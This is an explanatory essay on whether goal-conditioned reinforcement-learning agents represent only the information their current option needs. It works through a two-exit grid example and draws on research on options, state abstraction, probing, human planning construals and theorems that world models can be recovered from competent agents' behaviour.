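# Do goal-conditioned agents track only what their current option needs?

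## What it means to track only what the current option needs

A goal-conditioned agent is a computer program, usually a neural network, that takes in a goal along with its observations and outputs an action. The same network might steer a simulated robot to the north exit of a building when the goal is "north exit", and to the south exit when the goal changes. To act well, the agent needs information about its surroundings. It could represent as much of the building as possible at all times, or only the part relevant to its current course of action, adding the rest when needed. We can call the second approach a "focused world model", though this is not an established term in the field.

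Which arrangement trained networks learn is an empirical question, and it is easily confused with whether they track facts that never matter for their task. Many experiments compare those facts with ones that do matter, but few examine whether an agent stops tracking a fact that matters only for an option it could be pursuing but isn't.

### Agents, options and subgoals

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state and the action. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal-conditioned agent as a policy that maps the history so far, together with a goal, to an action. The simplest goals are states to reach. Longer goals are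 sequences of subgoals, intermediate states that the agent must reach in order. The agent can also have an either-or goal, which it satisfies by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might be told to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for an engineer if the repair seems difficult, but attempt the repair if engineers are scarce.

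Each of the robot's two courses of action is an option, as *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines the term. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is opening a door. The option may start wherever there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. An option is active while the agent is following that option's policy, and the other options available at that moment are inactive.

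*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), treats a goal as one kind of label for an option. A network given a particular goal behaves as the option for reaching that goal. Getting a key or reaching a doorway is a natural subgoal, because an agent must do so to get to a larger region beyond. The survey also allows for a single network that holds its options implicitly in its parameters, with no separate component for each. This complicates any test of whether an agent tracks only what its current option needs, since the experimenter may have to infer from behaviour which option is active.

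### A grid with two ways out

Suppose an agent is in a room five squares by five, with two exits. A locked door blocks one exit, and its key lies somewhere on the floor. A gate blocks the other and opens when a box rests on a pressure plate. The agent's goal is to get out, which is an either-or goal like the maintenance robot's. It can fetch the key and open the door, or push the box onto the plate and go through the gate.

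Four state variables describe the room: the agent's position, the key's location (a square or the agent's hand), the box's position and the colour of the walls. Suppose too that the layout keeps the box off every route to the key and the door. The example depends on this because a box that could block the way would matter to the key option as an obstacle.

The agent sets off for the key. Does it still represent where the box is?

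Tracking only what the current option needs leaves far fewer states to tell apart. With 25 squares for the agent, 26 possible key states, 25 squares for the box and, say, four wall colours, the room has up to 65,000 states. The key option needs to distinguish only 650 of them, the combinations of agent position and key state. A rule that groups states in this way is called a state abstraction.

Programmers have long designed agents by hand to track only what the current task needs. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (1999), Dietterich observed that a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen does not need to think about where the car is. He tested the idea on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger at one of four places and drives to another. The passenger's destination cannot affect any correct decision while the taxi is on its way to the pickup, so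 Dietterich let the pickup routine ignore it. This and similar simplifications cut the number of values the learning program stored from 14,000 to 632. Ordinary Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state, needed 3,000.

The taxi is the closest precedent for focus, but it differs from the room in two ways. Dietterich decided which variables each routine could ignore, whereas a neural network would have to learn which ones to ignore. The taxi will also certainly need the destination a few steps later, once the passenger is aboard, while the agent in the room may never need the box. Forgetting the box is therefore less risky than forgetting the destination, so evidence that a network keeps track of what its next subgoal requires would not show whether it also keeps track of its alternatives.

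### Wall colour, the box, and reasons to switch

The colour of the walls never matters, whichever exit the agent is heading for. A network that discards it is filtering out noise, which even a network that recorded everything else in the room might do. So if probes recover the key's position but not the wall colour, this shows that the agent is selective, but not whether it is focused, tracking only what its current option needs.

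The box's exact square matters for pushing the box but not for fetching the key. An agent with a complete world model would represent the box's position throughout, while an agent with a focused one would represent it while pushing the box but not while fetching the key. To tell which model an agent has, an experimenter has to examine the same variable in the same agent under different options, rather than compare different variables under a single option.

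Some facts bear on whether to switch. Suppose the box can slide. The agent is nine moves from getting out by the door, and at the outset the gate would have taken twelve. Then the box slides to a square beside the plate, and the gate now takes five. An agent that keeps an eye on its alternatives should turn round. Sutton and his co-authors gave the rule for this. Let Q(s, o) be the expected reward from state s if the agent carries option o through to its end, and V(s) the expected reward if it chooses afresh in s. The agent should interrupt o whenever

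Q(s, o) < V(s).

If the agent loses one point per move and always chooses the better option, Q is −9 and V is −5, so it should switch. The gain from reconsidering can be large. In a navigation task where every option led to a landmark, Sutton and colleagues found that an agent took 600 steps to reach the goal when it completed each option and 474 when it interrupted them. The best possible route took 425.

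How much a focused agent can leave out depends on how often it reconsiders its option. If it can interrupt the key option, it needs some information about the box to compute V(s) even while it is fetching the key. One bit, "the gate is now the quicker way out", would be enough to trigger the switch, and the agent could look for the exact square afterwards. An agent that kept only that bit about the box would still count as focused here, but a probe for the box's coordinates would not detect the bit. An agent that always finishes an option before choosing again, which Klissarov and colleagues describe as "call-and-return", doesn't need even the bit until the key option ends.

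### State representations and transition models

The phrase "world model" has no agreed meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes two overlapping senses in which researchers use it, one centred on understanding the present situation and the other on predicting what comes next. Research on agents has a similar split.

For some authors, a world model is a state representation, an encoding of how things are at this moment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", adopt this sense and expressly leave out the effects of actions. They picture a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces a camera's view of a living room to the robot's place on a floor plan. For others, a world model is a transition model, knowledge of what actions do. Richens and colleagues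 take this view, and count as a world model any approximation, within some bounded error, of the probabilities

P(next state = s′ | present state = s, action = a).

A state representation of the room contains facts such as "the box is on the second square of the top row", while a transition model contains rules such as "pushing the box from the left moves it one square to the right, unless a wall blocks it".

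An agent can have a state representation or a transition model without the other, and a network stores the two differently. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the agent acts. The activations, the numbers that the network's units take on as it processes an input, change at every step. General knowledge of how boxes move is presumably in the weights, so it remains while the agent fetches a key. The agent has to keep the box's current square in the activations or look again to find it. The question about focus therefore mainly concerns the state representation. A transition model could be focused only in a weaker sense, in that the network might work out where the box would go next only when the agent is about to push it.

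### Decodable, used, or recoverable from behaviour

"Track", like "world model", is ambiguous. It can mean that a fact is decodable from the agent's current activations, that the agent uses the fact to choose its actions, or that an observer can recover the fact from the agent's behavior across many goals.

Experimenters test decodability with a probe, a small classifier or regressor. They run the agent through many episodes, record its activations and the true position of the box, and train the probe to predict the position from the activations. If the probe does well on episodes it was not trained on, the position is decodable. The probe must be simple, often no more than a weighted sum, because a powerful one might compute the position itself from partial information in the activations. Li and colleagues add that if an equally simple function could read a fact from the agent's raw input,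 finding that fact in the activations reveals little about what the network has learned. In the room, an agent that sees the whole floor at every step may encode the box's position merely because the box is in view. A box that has gone out of view provides a clearer test, because the agent must remember its position.

A network may not use a fact that can be decoded from its activations. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal layer has two parts, one containing a world model and the other supplying everything the output depends on. A probe would find the world model, but the network would behave the same without it. To show that a network uses a fact, the experimenter needs an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. In an early example from 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked the sentiment of the text in a network trained to predict the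 next character of Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed the unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

The corresponding experiment in the room would be to overwrite the agent's representation of the box's position, to place the box beside the plate, and see whether the agent turns round. If it keeps walking towards the key, it is not using the box's position at that moment. The same edit might have a large effect later, such as when the key turns out not to fit.

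In practice as well as in principle, a model may not use information that can be decoded from its activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written out as text. From its activations at a few points in the prompt, they could decode a rough map showing the agent and the goal. But when they altered the activations at those same points, one layer at a time, the model's choice of action did not change. It changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either in the part of the text that described the grid or just before the action. The experiment therefore did not establish that the model used the map at the points where it could be decoded.

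Richens and colleagues' method uses only an agent's behaviour, not its activations. They give the agent a series of either-or goals and note which alternative it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the one more likely to succeed, so its choices carry information about the probabilities involved, and an observer can estimate the transition model from enough of them. This procedure could show that the agent's policy as a whole reflects how boxes move, but not that the box's position is present in the agent's activations halfway to the key. An agent could therefore pass this test and still have a focused state representation, reading off the box's position afresh whenever a goal requires it.

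An agent's behaviour can also provide evidence about its state representation if the experimenter changes the goal midway. Suppose the agent is on its way to the key, the box is out of sight, and the new goal is to leave by the gate. If the agent heads straight for the box, wherever the box is in that episode, it must have kept the box's position in some form. If it starts searching instead, it probably had not kept that information.

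### What a failed probe means

Interpretability research tries to work out from a network's internals what it is computing and why. For an agent, that would ideally include the other options it could switch to. If agents keep a complete state representation, someone reading the activations during the walk to the key could find the agent's estimate of where the box is and judge how readily the agent might change course. If agents are focused, the same reading would reveal little or nothing about the box, even though the agent could push it competently as soon as the goal changed. The failed probe would therefore not show that the agent has learned nothing about boxes or is unable to take the other exit.

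A probe can also miss information that the model does hold. On 11-by-11 grids, Arghal and colleagues identified the contents of 75.7% of squares with a probe that had a hidden layer, but only 39.1% with a linear probe on the same model. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had hardly any map. So when a probe cannot find the box during the walk to the key, the agent may have temporarily stopped tracking the box, may hold it in a form the probe cannot read, or may never have learned to represent boxes.

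If the probe succeeds while the agent is pushing the box, that would rule out the last of these but not a change of format, because the network may encode the box one way when the agent is pushing it and another way when the agent is walking past. A probe trained only on box-pushing episodes could then fail during key-fetching even though the network still encodes the box. The experimenter therefore needs to train a fresh probe on key-fetching episodes before concluding that the agent has stopped tracking the box.

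## What an agent must keep to carry out, choose or switch options

How much of its surroundings an agent has to represent depends on whether it is carrying out an option, choosing between options or reconsidering one it has started. We can count the difference in the small room with two exits, where the agent can stand on any of 25 squares, as before. Suppose the key is either on one of four squares or in the agent's hand, and the box slides between five stops along a groove in the wall, with the pressure plate at the last stop. Neither the key nor the box can block the way to the other or to an exit. The walls are grey or blue. With 25 positions, 5 key states, 5 box states and 2 colours, the room has 1,250 states.

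### Carrying out an option and choosing one

Sutton and colleagues write an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the initiation set, the policy π(s, a) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the termination condition β(s) gives the probability of stopping in s.

For "fetch the key and leave by the door", π depends on where the agent and the key are, and β is 1 once the agent is through the door and 0 until then. Neither function depends on the box or the wall colour, so the agent has to distinguish only 25 × 5 = 125 states to carry out the option. "Push the box and leave by the gate" also requires 125 states, one for each combination of agent position and box stop.

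The initiation set can shrink the problem further, because a policy need not cover states where its option never runs. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot docking with its battery charger. The designer could define the docking policy only for states where the charger is in sight, and have the option stop whenever the robot loses sight of it. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, noted that much of the later work on discovering options ignored the initiation set, which is hard to learn from data.

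To choose between options, the agent compares their values:

Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

Here r(s, o) is the expected reward while option o runs, p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o ends in s′ (discounted for the time it takes), and V(s′) is the value of choosing again from s′. Both options in the room end outside it, so if each move earns a reward of −1, the value of an option is minus the number of moves it takes. The value of the key option depends on the agent's position and the key, and the value of the box option depends on the agent's position and the box. An agent that compares the two options can ignore only the wall colour. It needs the other three variables, which have up to 25 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations.

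The 625 depends on this agent's options as well as on the room. Without the box option, the agent would not need information about the box when choosing. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) builds on the general result that an agent's skills determine which abstract representation suits the problem of choosing among them.

### Three kinds of state abstraction

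In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman brought the existing definitions of state abstraction into a single scheme. They treat an abstraction as a function φ that assigns each state to a group, and classify abstractions by what states in the same group must share.

Model-irrelevance is the strictest. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then for every action a and every group x,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a),

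where R is the reward and the sums run over the states s′ in group x. An agent that knows only the current group can still predict its rewards and which group comes next. What it loses is the detail within groups. Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, call this "world-irrelevance" and use the scheme to probe language models.

Q*-irrelevance requires only that if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then

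Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a,

where Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes a and acts optimally afterwards. This preserves how good each action is but not what the action would lead to. The weakest of the three, π*-irrelevance, requires only that

π*(s₁) = π*(s₂),

so that the best action is the same throughout a group. It discards how good that action is and how the others compare.

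All three kinds of abstraction allow the agent to discard the wall colour, so we can't tell which kind a network has learned from evidence that it ignores the colour. They differ over the box. For the goal of getting out by either exit, model-irrelevance may need all 625 combinations. If the agent has six actions (four moves, picking up the key and pushing the box), π*-irrelevance needs at most six groups, one for each action that might be best.

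A small grid world in Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* shows how much the choice of abstraction matters. The state has four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour and carries a penalty that grows with the current colour. The action never helps, so an optimal agent never takes it. The Q* abstraction still kept the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for that action. The π* abstraction dropped the colour and one of the coordinates. Both abstractions dropped the counter, which affects nothing. The counter is like the wall colour in the room, while the grid's colour is more like the box, because it matters only for something the agent won't do.

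The extra compression can prevent some methods from finding an optimal policy. Walsh and colleagues report that planning and Q-learning still find one with Q*-irrelevant groups, but can settle on a worse policy with π*-irrelevant groups, which may combine states of very different value. Methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, may still succeed. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) describes one such way to reach π*-irrelevance, by training an encoder and a policy together on reward alone. This training requires only that the agent choose the right action in each state, but it doesn't prevent the agent from keeping more information than that choice needs. An agent that puts every state in its own group satisfies all three definitions, so only experiments can show whether an agent actually discards what the theory allows it to.

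What an agent must keep also depends on whether "action" means a single move or a whole option. Suppose the door is nine moves away and the gate twelve, so the two options are worth −9 and −12. If the box were further from the plate, the second option might be worth −15, so an agent that stores a value for each option must know where the box is. But one step towards the box and away from the key is worth −11 whether the gate would have taken twelve moves or fifteen, because the best continuation is to turn back. An agent could therefore know the exact value of every available move and have no record of where the box is, beyond the fact that the gate is too far away to be worth using.

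### Commitment and interruption

Suppose the agent always finishes the option it has started. If it chooses the key in two episodes that differ only in where the box is, it makes the same moves and ends the option at the same time in both, because neither π nor β for the key option depends on the box. It can therefore drop the box from its state representation as soon as it has chosen, without changing what it does. Such an agent needs up to 625 states when choosing an option and 125 while carrying it out.

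Tracking only what the current subtask needs doesn't have to disrupt learning either. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich proved that his learning method still converges when each subtask ignores variables that affect neither its rewards nor the variables it keeps.

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that interrupts its option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s) does at least as well from every starting state as it would by finishing its options. It does strictly better from any state where there is some chance that it will later interrupt. The theorem still holds if the agent interrupts in only some of the states where Q(s, o) < V(s), so an agent could look at the box every few moves and get part of the benefit. But an agent that compares all its options at every step has to keep up to 625 states apart the whole time.

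In a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, being allowed to interrupt an option doesn't change what the agent must keep track of. Let D be the number of moves left by the door and G the number left by the gate, and suppose the agent chose the door because D was no larger than G. Each move along the best route to the door reduces D by one and G by at most one, so G never becomes smaller than D. An agent that chose correctly at the start can therefore forget the box, even if it is allowed to switch.

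The agent has reason to watch the box only if the original comparison might not hold, because the box might slide by itself, the agent's moves might sometimes fail, or its first estimate might have been wrong. If the box does slide, keeping only one bit, whether the gate is now the quicker way out, would cut the 625 combinations to 250. But updating that bit may require more information than the bit itself. If the agent hears the box slide two stops to the left but can't see it, it has to know the old stop to work out the new one. *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models* (Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh) makes the general point that a model of a few features of interest usually has to draw finer distinctions than those features alone.

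In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, the agent saved time by switching early to an option it was going to use anyway. In their landmark task, it set off for the next landmark before it had quite reached the current one. In another task, the agent had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one option that brought it to a halt at 1 and another that took it on to 2. Interrupting the first option cut the time from over 200 steps to 121. Because the savings in both tasks came from attending to the next option in the plan, the experiments don't measure how much an agent gains by tracking a rival option.

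### Facts in view and facts out of view

Even a committed agent may eventually need the box, for example if the key doesn't fit. Let p be the probability that the agent needs the box, and c the number of extra moves it then takes to find it again. Forgetting the box adds p × c moves on average, which the agent can weigh against the effort of remembering it. If the box is in plain view, c is zero, since the agent only has to look. If the box is hidden and the agent has to inspect the five stops in turn, at one move each, c is about three. With a one-in-ten chance of needing the box, forgetting it then adds about 0.3 moves on average.

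In Dietterich's taxi task, p is 1 for the destination. The taxi could ignore the destination on the way to the pickup only because it stayed available in the state. A driver who heard it once and could not ask again would have to remember it.

When the agent cannot see everything, the definitions have to apply to histories (everything the agent has observed and done so far) instead of states. *Bridging State and History Representations* defines φ as π*-irrelevant if φ(h₁) = φ(h₂) implies π*(h₁) = π*(h₂). For example, an agent might see the box at different stops in two histories, then turn away and set off for the key in both. The best next move is the same, so the definition allows the agent to treat the two histories as one. If the key then fails, the best moves differ, and the agent has to tell the histories apart again.

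Whether the agent can do so depends on how its memory works. A recurrent network carries a summary forward from step to step, and once it has merged two histories, it cannot tell them apart unless a new observation reveals the difference. It therefore has to keep the box's stop throughout the walk to the key, even though the stop affects none of the moves along the way. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back at earlier inputs as long as they remain in its context, so it is closer to the agent with the box in view, and forgetting does it less harm.

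### Learning a separate abstraction for each option

Dietterich chose by hand what each of the taxi's routines could ignore. Jonsson and Barto automated this choice in the early 2000s, in *Automated State Abstraction for Options using the U-Tree Algorithm*. They gave each option its own decision tree, which at first treated all states alike. The program split a group of states in two when a statistical test indicated that the halves led to different future rewards. The taxi task has 500 states, and the agent had to learn five policies, four for driving to particular places and one for the whole task. Without abstraction, these policies would have had to distinguish 2,500 states in total. The trees needed 189 on average over ten runs, compared with 106 in Dietterich's hand-made version.

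In *Efficient Skill Learning using Abstraction Selection* (2009), Konidaris and Barto had a simulated agent choose which variables to use for each option. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, which it moves over objects such as a light switch and a ball. Learning the whole task required 120 variables, but learning a single option, such as moving the hand to the switch, required only two, the horizontal and vertical distances between them. The researchers supplied 15 such pairs of distances, one for each combination of effector (eye, hand or marker) and object. When the agent created a new option, it scored each pair by how well it predicted reward on a few sample runs, minus a penalty for the number of parameters. With the simplest predictor, the agent picked the right pair every time after about nine runs. Agents that used the right pair also learned better policies than agents that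 used all the distances.

In both systems, different options use different variables, as focus requires, but this separation is built in. Each option has its own tree or its own pair of variables, so the agent changes representation whenever it changes option. A goal-conditioned network uses the same units for all its options, and nothing in its design makes it drop one option's variables when it switches to another. Jonsson and Barto's taxi could also observe its whole state at every step, so they set its trees to use no history. The taxi could safely ignore a variable during one option because it could read the value again when it switched.

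### Models that cover only some options

An agent can also use a partial transition model, which makes predictions for only some situations or about only some parts of what the agent observes. In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) developed partial models of the first kind for options. They start from "intents", which are desired outcomes such as having the passenger aboard. An option is "affordable" in a state if its outcome there would be close enough to an intent, and the agent models only affordable pairs of state and option.

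They proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by planning with such a model. In the simplest case, where intents concern only the state in which an option ends, the loss is at most

[2R / (1 − γ)²] × [2γζ + √(log(2KM / δ) / 2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the most reward an option can earn, γ the discount factor, n the amount of training data, K the number of state–option pairs in the model and M the number of policies the agent might adopt. The mismatch between intents and real outcomes is ζ. Modelling fewer pairs reduces K, so the agent can learn an adequate model from less data. But if the intents describe the outcomes badly, ζ rises and can cancel the gain.

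Khetarpal and colleagues also tested this on the taxi. With 75 options and 500 states, there are 37,500 option-state pairs to model. Cutting these to 25,000, by leaving out options that only drove somewhere, made no significant difference. Cutting them to 4,000, by keeping only pickups and drop-offs at the four designated places, let the agent learn from much less data. A version that learned which pairs to keep ended up with 2,000. The benefit came from restricting the pairs used to train the model, since success did not improve when the researchers trained a model on all the pairs and restricted only the planning.

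This selectivity applies to the transition model and does not make the state representation focused. The agent leaves out options that hardly ever help, such as dropping a passenger at a random square. In the room, the key option and the box option both lead to an exit, so both would count as affordances, and an agent with this kind of partial model would keep modelling the box while it fetched the key.

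### How people simplify a problem in order to plan

Psychologists have a theory of when leaving things out pays. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, propose that people plan with a "construal", a subset of the cause-and-effect relationships in a task. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

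Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U is how well that plan works in the real task, and the penalty C is the number of relationships in the construal. A plan that ignores the sofa may look excellent in the construal, but U is lower if the person walks into the sofa.

In the room, the door is nine moves away and the gate twelve. The key opens the door, and the box on the plate opens the gate. A construal with only the key relationship scores −9 − 1 = −10. Including both relationships scores −11, because the box subtracts another point without changing the plan. The box alone scores −13, so the best construal includes only the key. If the box were close enough for the gate to take five moves, the best construal would include only the box and score −6. Someone would therefore have to know where the box is to know whether to leave it out. Ho and colleagues calculated the best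 construals by trying every subset, and they leave the question of how people find good ones to later research.

Obstacles work differently from opportunities. Leaving out the box does not harm the plan as long as the gate is the slower way out, but if the person leaves out a wall across a shortcut, the shortcut looks open and the plan fails. A good construal therefore includes facts about a route the person will not take, if those facts are the reason for not taking it.

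Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory gave each of the 84 obstacles a probability of being in the construal. Obstacles with a probability above 0.5 were much more likely to have an average awareness rating above the midpoint of the scale (χ² = 23.03, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness was 0.133 higher for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability. When people could see the obstacles only before they moved, and so had to plan the whole route in advance, the increase in awareness was 0.115.

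A second set of mazes contained obstacles that were far from the best path but important for planning it. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and said which one had been in it. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. To check that the results came from planning, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people for the same length of time without asking them to plan. Another 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. After the researchers controlled for both groups' answers, the theory still helped explain the planners' memories. In another version, people uncovered obstacles one at a time with a computer mouse, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at and for how long. The researchers also compared the theory with ten other explanations, including distance from the path and the side effects of ordinary search. It was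 one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures.

These experiments are good evidence that people are selective when they plan, and that what they consider can include a fact about a rejected route. They are weaker evidence about what people keep in mind once they are on the way. In the first experiment, participants reported how aware they had been of an obstacle "at any point", which would not distinguish someone who forgot it after the first move from someone who kept it in mind throughout. Ho and colleagues extended the theory to let a planner change construal from one part of a maze to the next, and this version also fitted the data. But the data consisted of one average score per obstacle, with no record of when anyone stopped thinking about it.

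*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to the richer setting of driving, and tries to infer from someone's behaviour what they tend to overlook. Its construals select which objects enter the state representation, whereas those of Ho and colleagues keep the set of states unchanged and simplify the transition model. A driver who is overtaking, for instance, might represent only the car ahead and miss one in the passing lane. The second car matters to overtaking, so a driver who represented it would be tracking what the current option needs, not monitoring an alternative.

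## What theorems say about the world model inside a goal-conditioned policy

The definitions of state abstraction allow an agent to forget the box while it fetches the key. A theorem by Richens and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They proved that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate transition model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. If every such agent has a complete model, it may seem that none can track only what its current option needs. Whether that follows depends on how an observer recovers the model.

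### Competence across many goals

The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state at every step.

The theorem's subgoals can specify actions as well as states, and each must be met now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its sequence, so "get the key, then open the door" has depth 2. An either-or goal has the depth of its longest alternative.

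Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is optimal. They give it a failure rate δ, and require that for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the policy alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

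|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if δ = 0 and about 0.14 if δ = 0.5. The bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. For a rare event with P = 0.01 at the same depth, however, the bound is 0.02 even with δ = 0. That is twice the event's probability, so a competent agent need not have learned that the event ever happens.

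### How a first move reveals a probability

Suppose that a push moves the box one stop along its groove 70% of the time, and that otherwise the box sticks. The agent has learned this, and an observer wants to find it out by watching the agent. The observer sets a goal that involves 25 pushes, with the agent returning the box to the same stop after each one. The agent can either

- step left first, and then have the box move on at most k of the 25 pushes, or
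- step right first, and then have it move on more than k.

After the agent's first step, the number of successful pushes is random, so its only real decision is which way to step. The chance of at most 17 successes is 49%, and the chance of at most 18 is 66%. A perfect agent therefore steps right for every k up to 17 and left from 18 onwards. The observer raises k from zero until the agent steps left, at k = 18, and estimates the probability that a push succeeds as 18/25 = 0.72.

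A less competent agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an alternative only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the other one. Here the agent must therefore switch at 17, 18 or 19, which gives an estimate between 0.68 and 0.76. The goal has depth 51 because each push adds two subgoals (getting into position to push, and the outcome) and the first step adds one more. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

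These goals are unwieldy because each order in which the 25 pushes could succeed or fail counts as a separate sequence, which makes over 33 million sequences. Cifuentes (2026) showed in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that either-or goals with just two sequences are enough. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If pushes work 70% of the time, the agent should prefer three successes in a row (34% likely) to one failure (30%), but one failure to four successes in a row (24%). From those two choices, the observer can tell that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

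### One-step goals and an experimental check

The theorem depends on goals with several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues considered agents whose goals must be met immediately after the first action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. For example, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. If an optimal agent has only one-step goals, its choices are therefore compatible with every possible value of a transition probability, so an observer can't recover even a rough model from them.

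The researchers tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

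These agents built an explicit transition model from their experience and planned with it. The extraction procedure had access only to their choices, so the test shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that a network without a built-in model would learn one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, δ has to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives already succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices carry no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

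Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state, even when every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals have no time limit, so only the agent's first step requires any knowledge. After that, it can act at random and will eventually take the right action in the right state, which makes it as likely to succeed as an agent that plans every move.

An agent could therefore be optimal for every goal in the proof without having a state representation. It would need to know how often pushes succeed, but would never need to know where the box was. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. He adds that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true state, an agent that could see nothing could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

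Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also study partially observable environments, but the model they recover predicts the agent's observations. They proved that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode such a model. Their observer can restart an episode, recreate the same history at least approximately, and query the agent again from the same point. This result is closer to the case of a box that has gone out of sight, because what the agent should expect to see next can depend on what it saw earlier.

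### Complete across goals, selective under one

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. The observer learns from each query only which of two first actions the agent prefers, so reconstructing the full model takes thousands of queries, each with a different goal. While the agent pursues any one of those goals, its network only has to produce the next action.

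Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations under all the goals taken together, but under a single goal they only have to determine what the agent does for that goal.

A focused agent could therefore satisfy the theorem by looking at the box again whenever a new goal involved it. It could do so without taking any extra steps, because the theorem assumes that the agent always sees the full state. An observer who queried this agent under enough goals would recover a complete transition model, even though a probe would detect no trace of the box while the agent walked to the key.

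None of the goals in the proof can test focus, because a test of focus needs a fact that matters only for the alternative the agent has rejected. In the either-or goals, both alternatives depend on how often pushes succeed, whether the agent is aiming for at most 17 successful pushes or for more than 17. In the room, by contrast, the key matters for one exit and the box for the other. The either-or goals do require the agent to compare alternatives, but it does this before its first move. That move rules out the other alternative, so the agent has no reason to reconsider.

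The timing is also wrong for such a test, because Richens and colleagues measure competence from the start of an episode and keep the goal the same throughout. The goal never changes when the agent is halfway to the key, so an agent that had stopped tracking the box by then would do just as well as one that still tracked it.

The theorem also doesn't show whether agents filter out facts that never matter, such as the wall colour. It covers goals about every state the agent can reach, so if the agent could repaint the walls, some of its goals would be about their colour.

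The theorem does rule out a more extreme focus, in which the agent never learns how boxes behave because it usually leaves by the door. Such an agent would fail at goals that involve pushing the box. A generally competent agent that ignores the box while fetching the key must still be able to use what it has learned about boxes when the goal changes.

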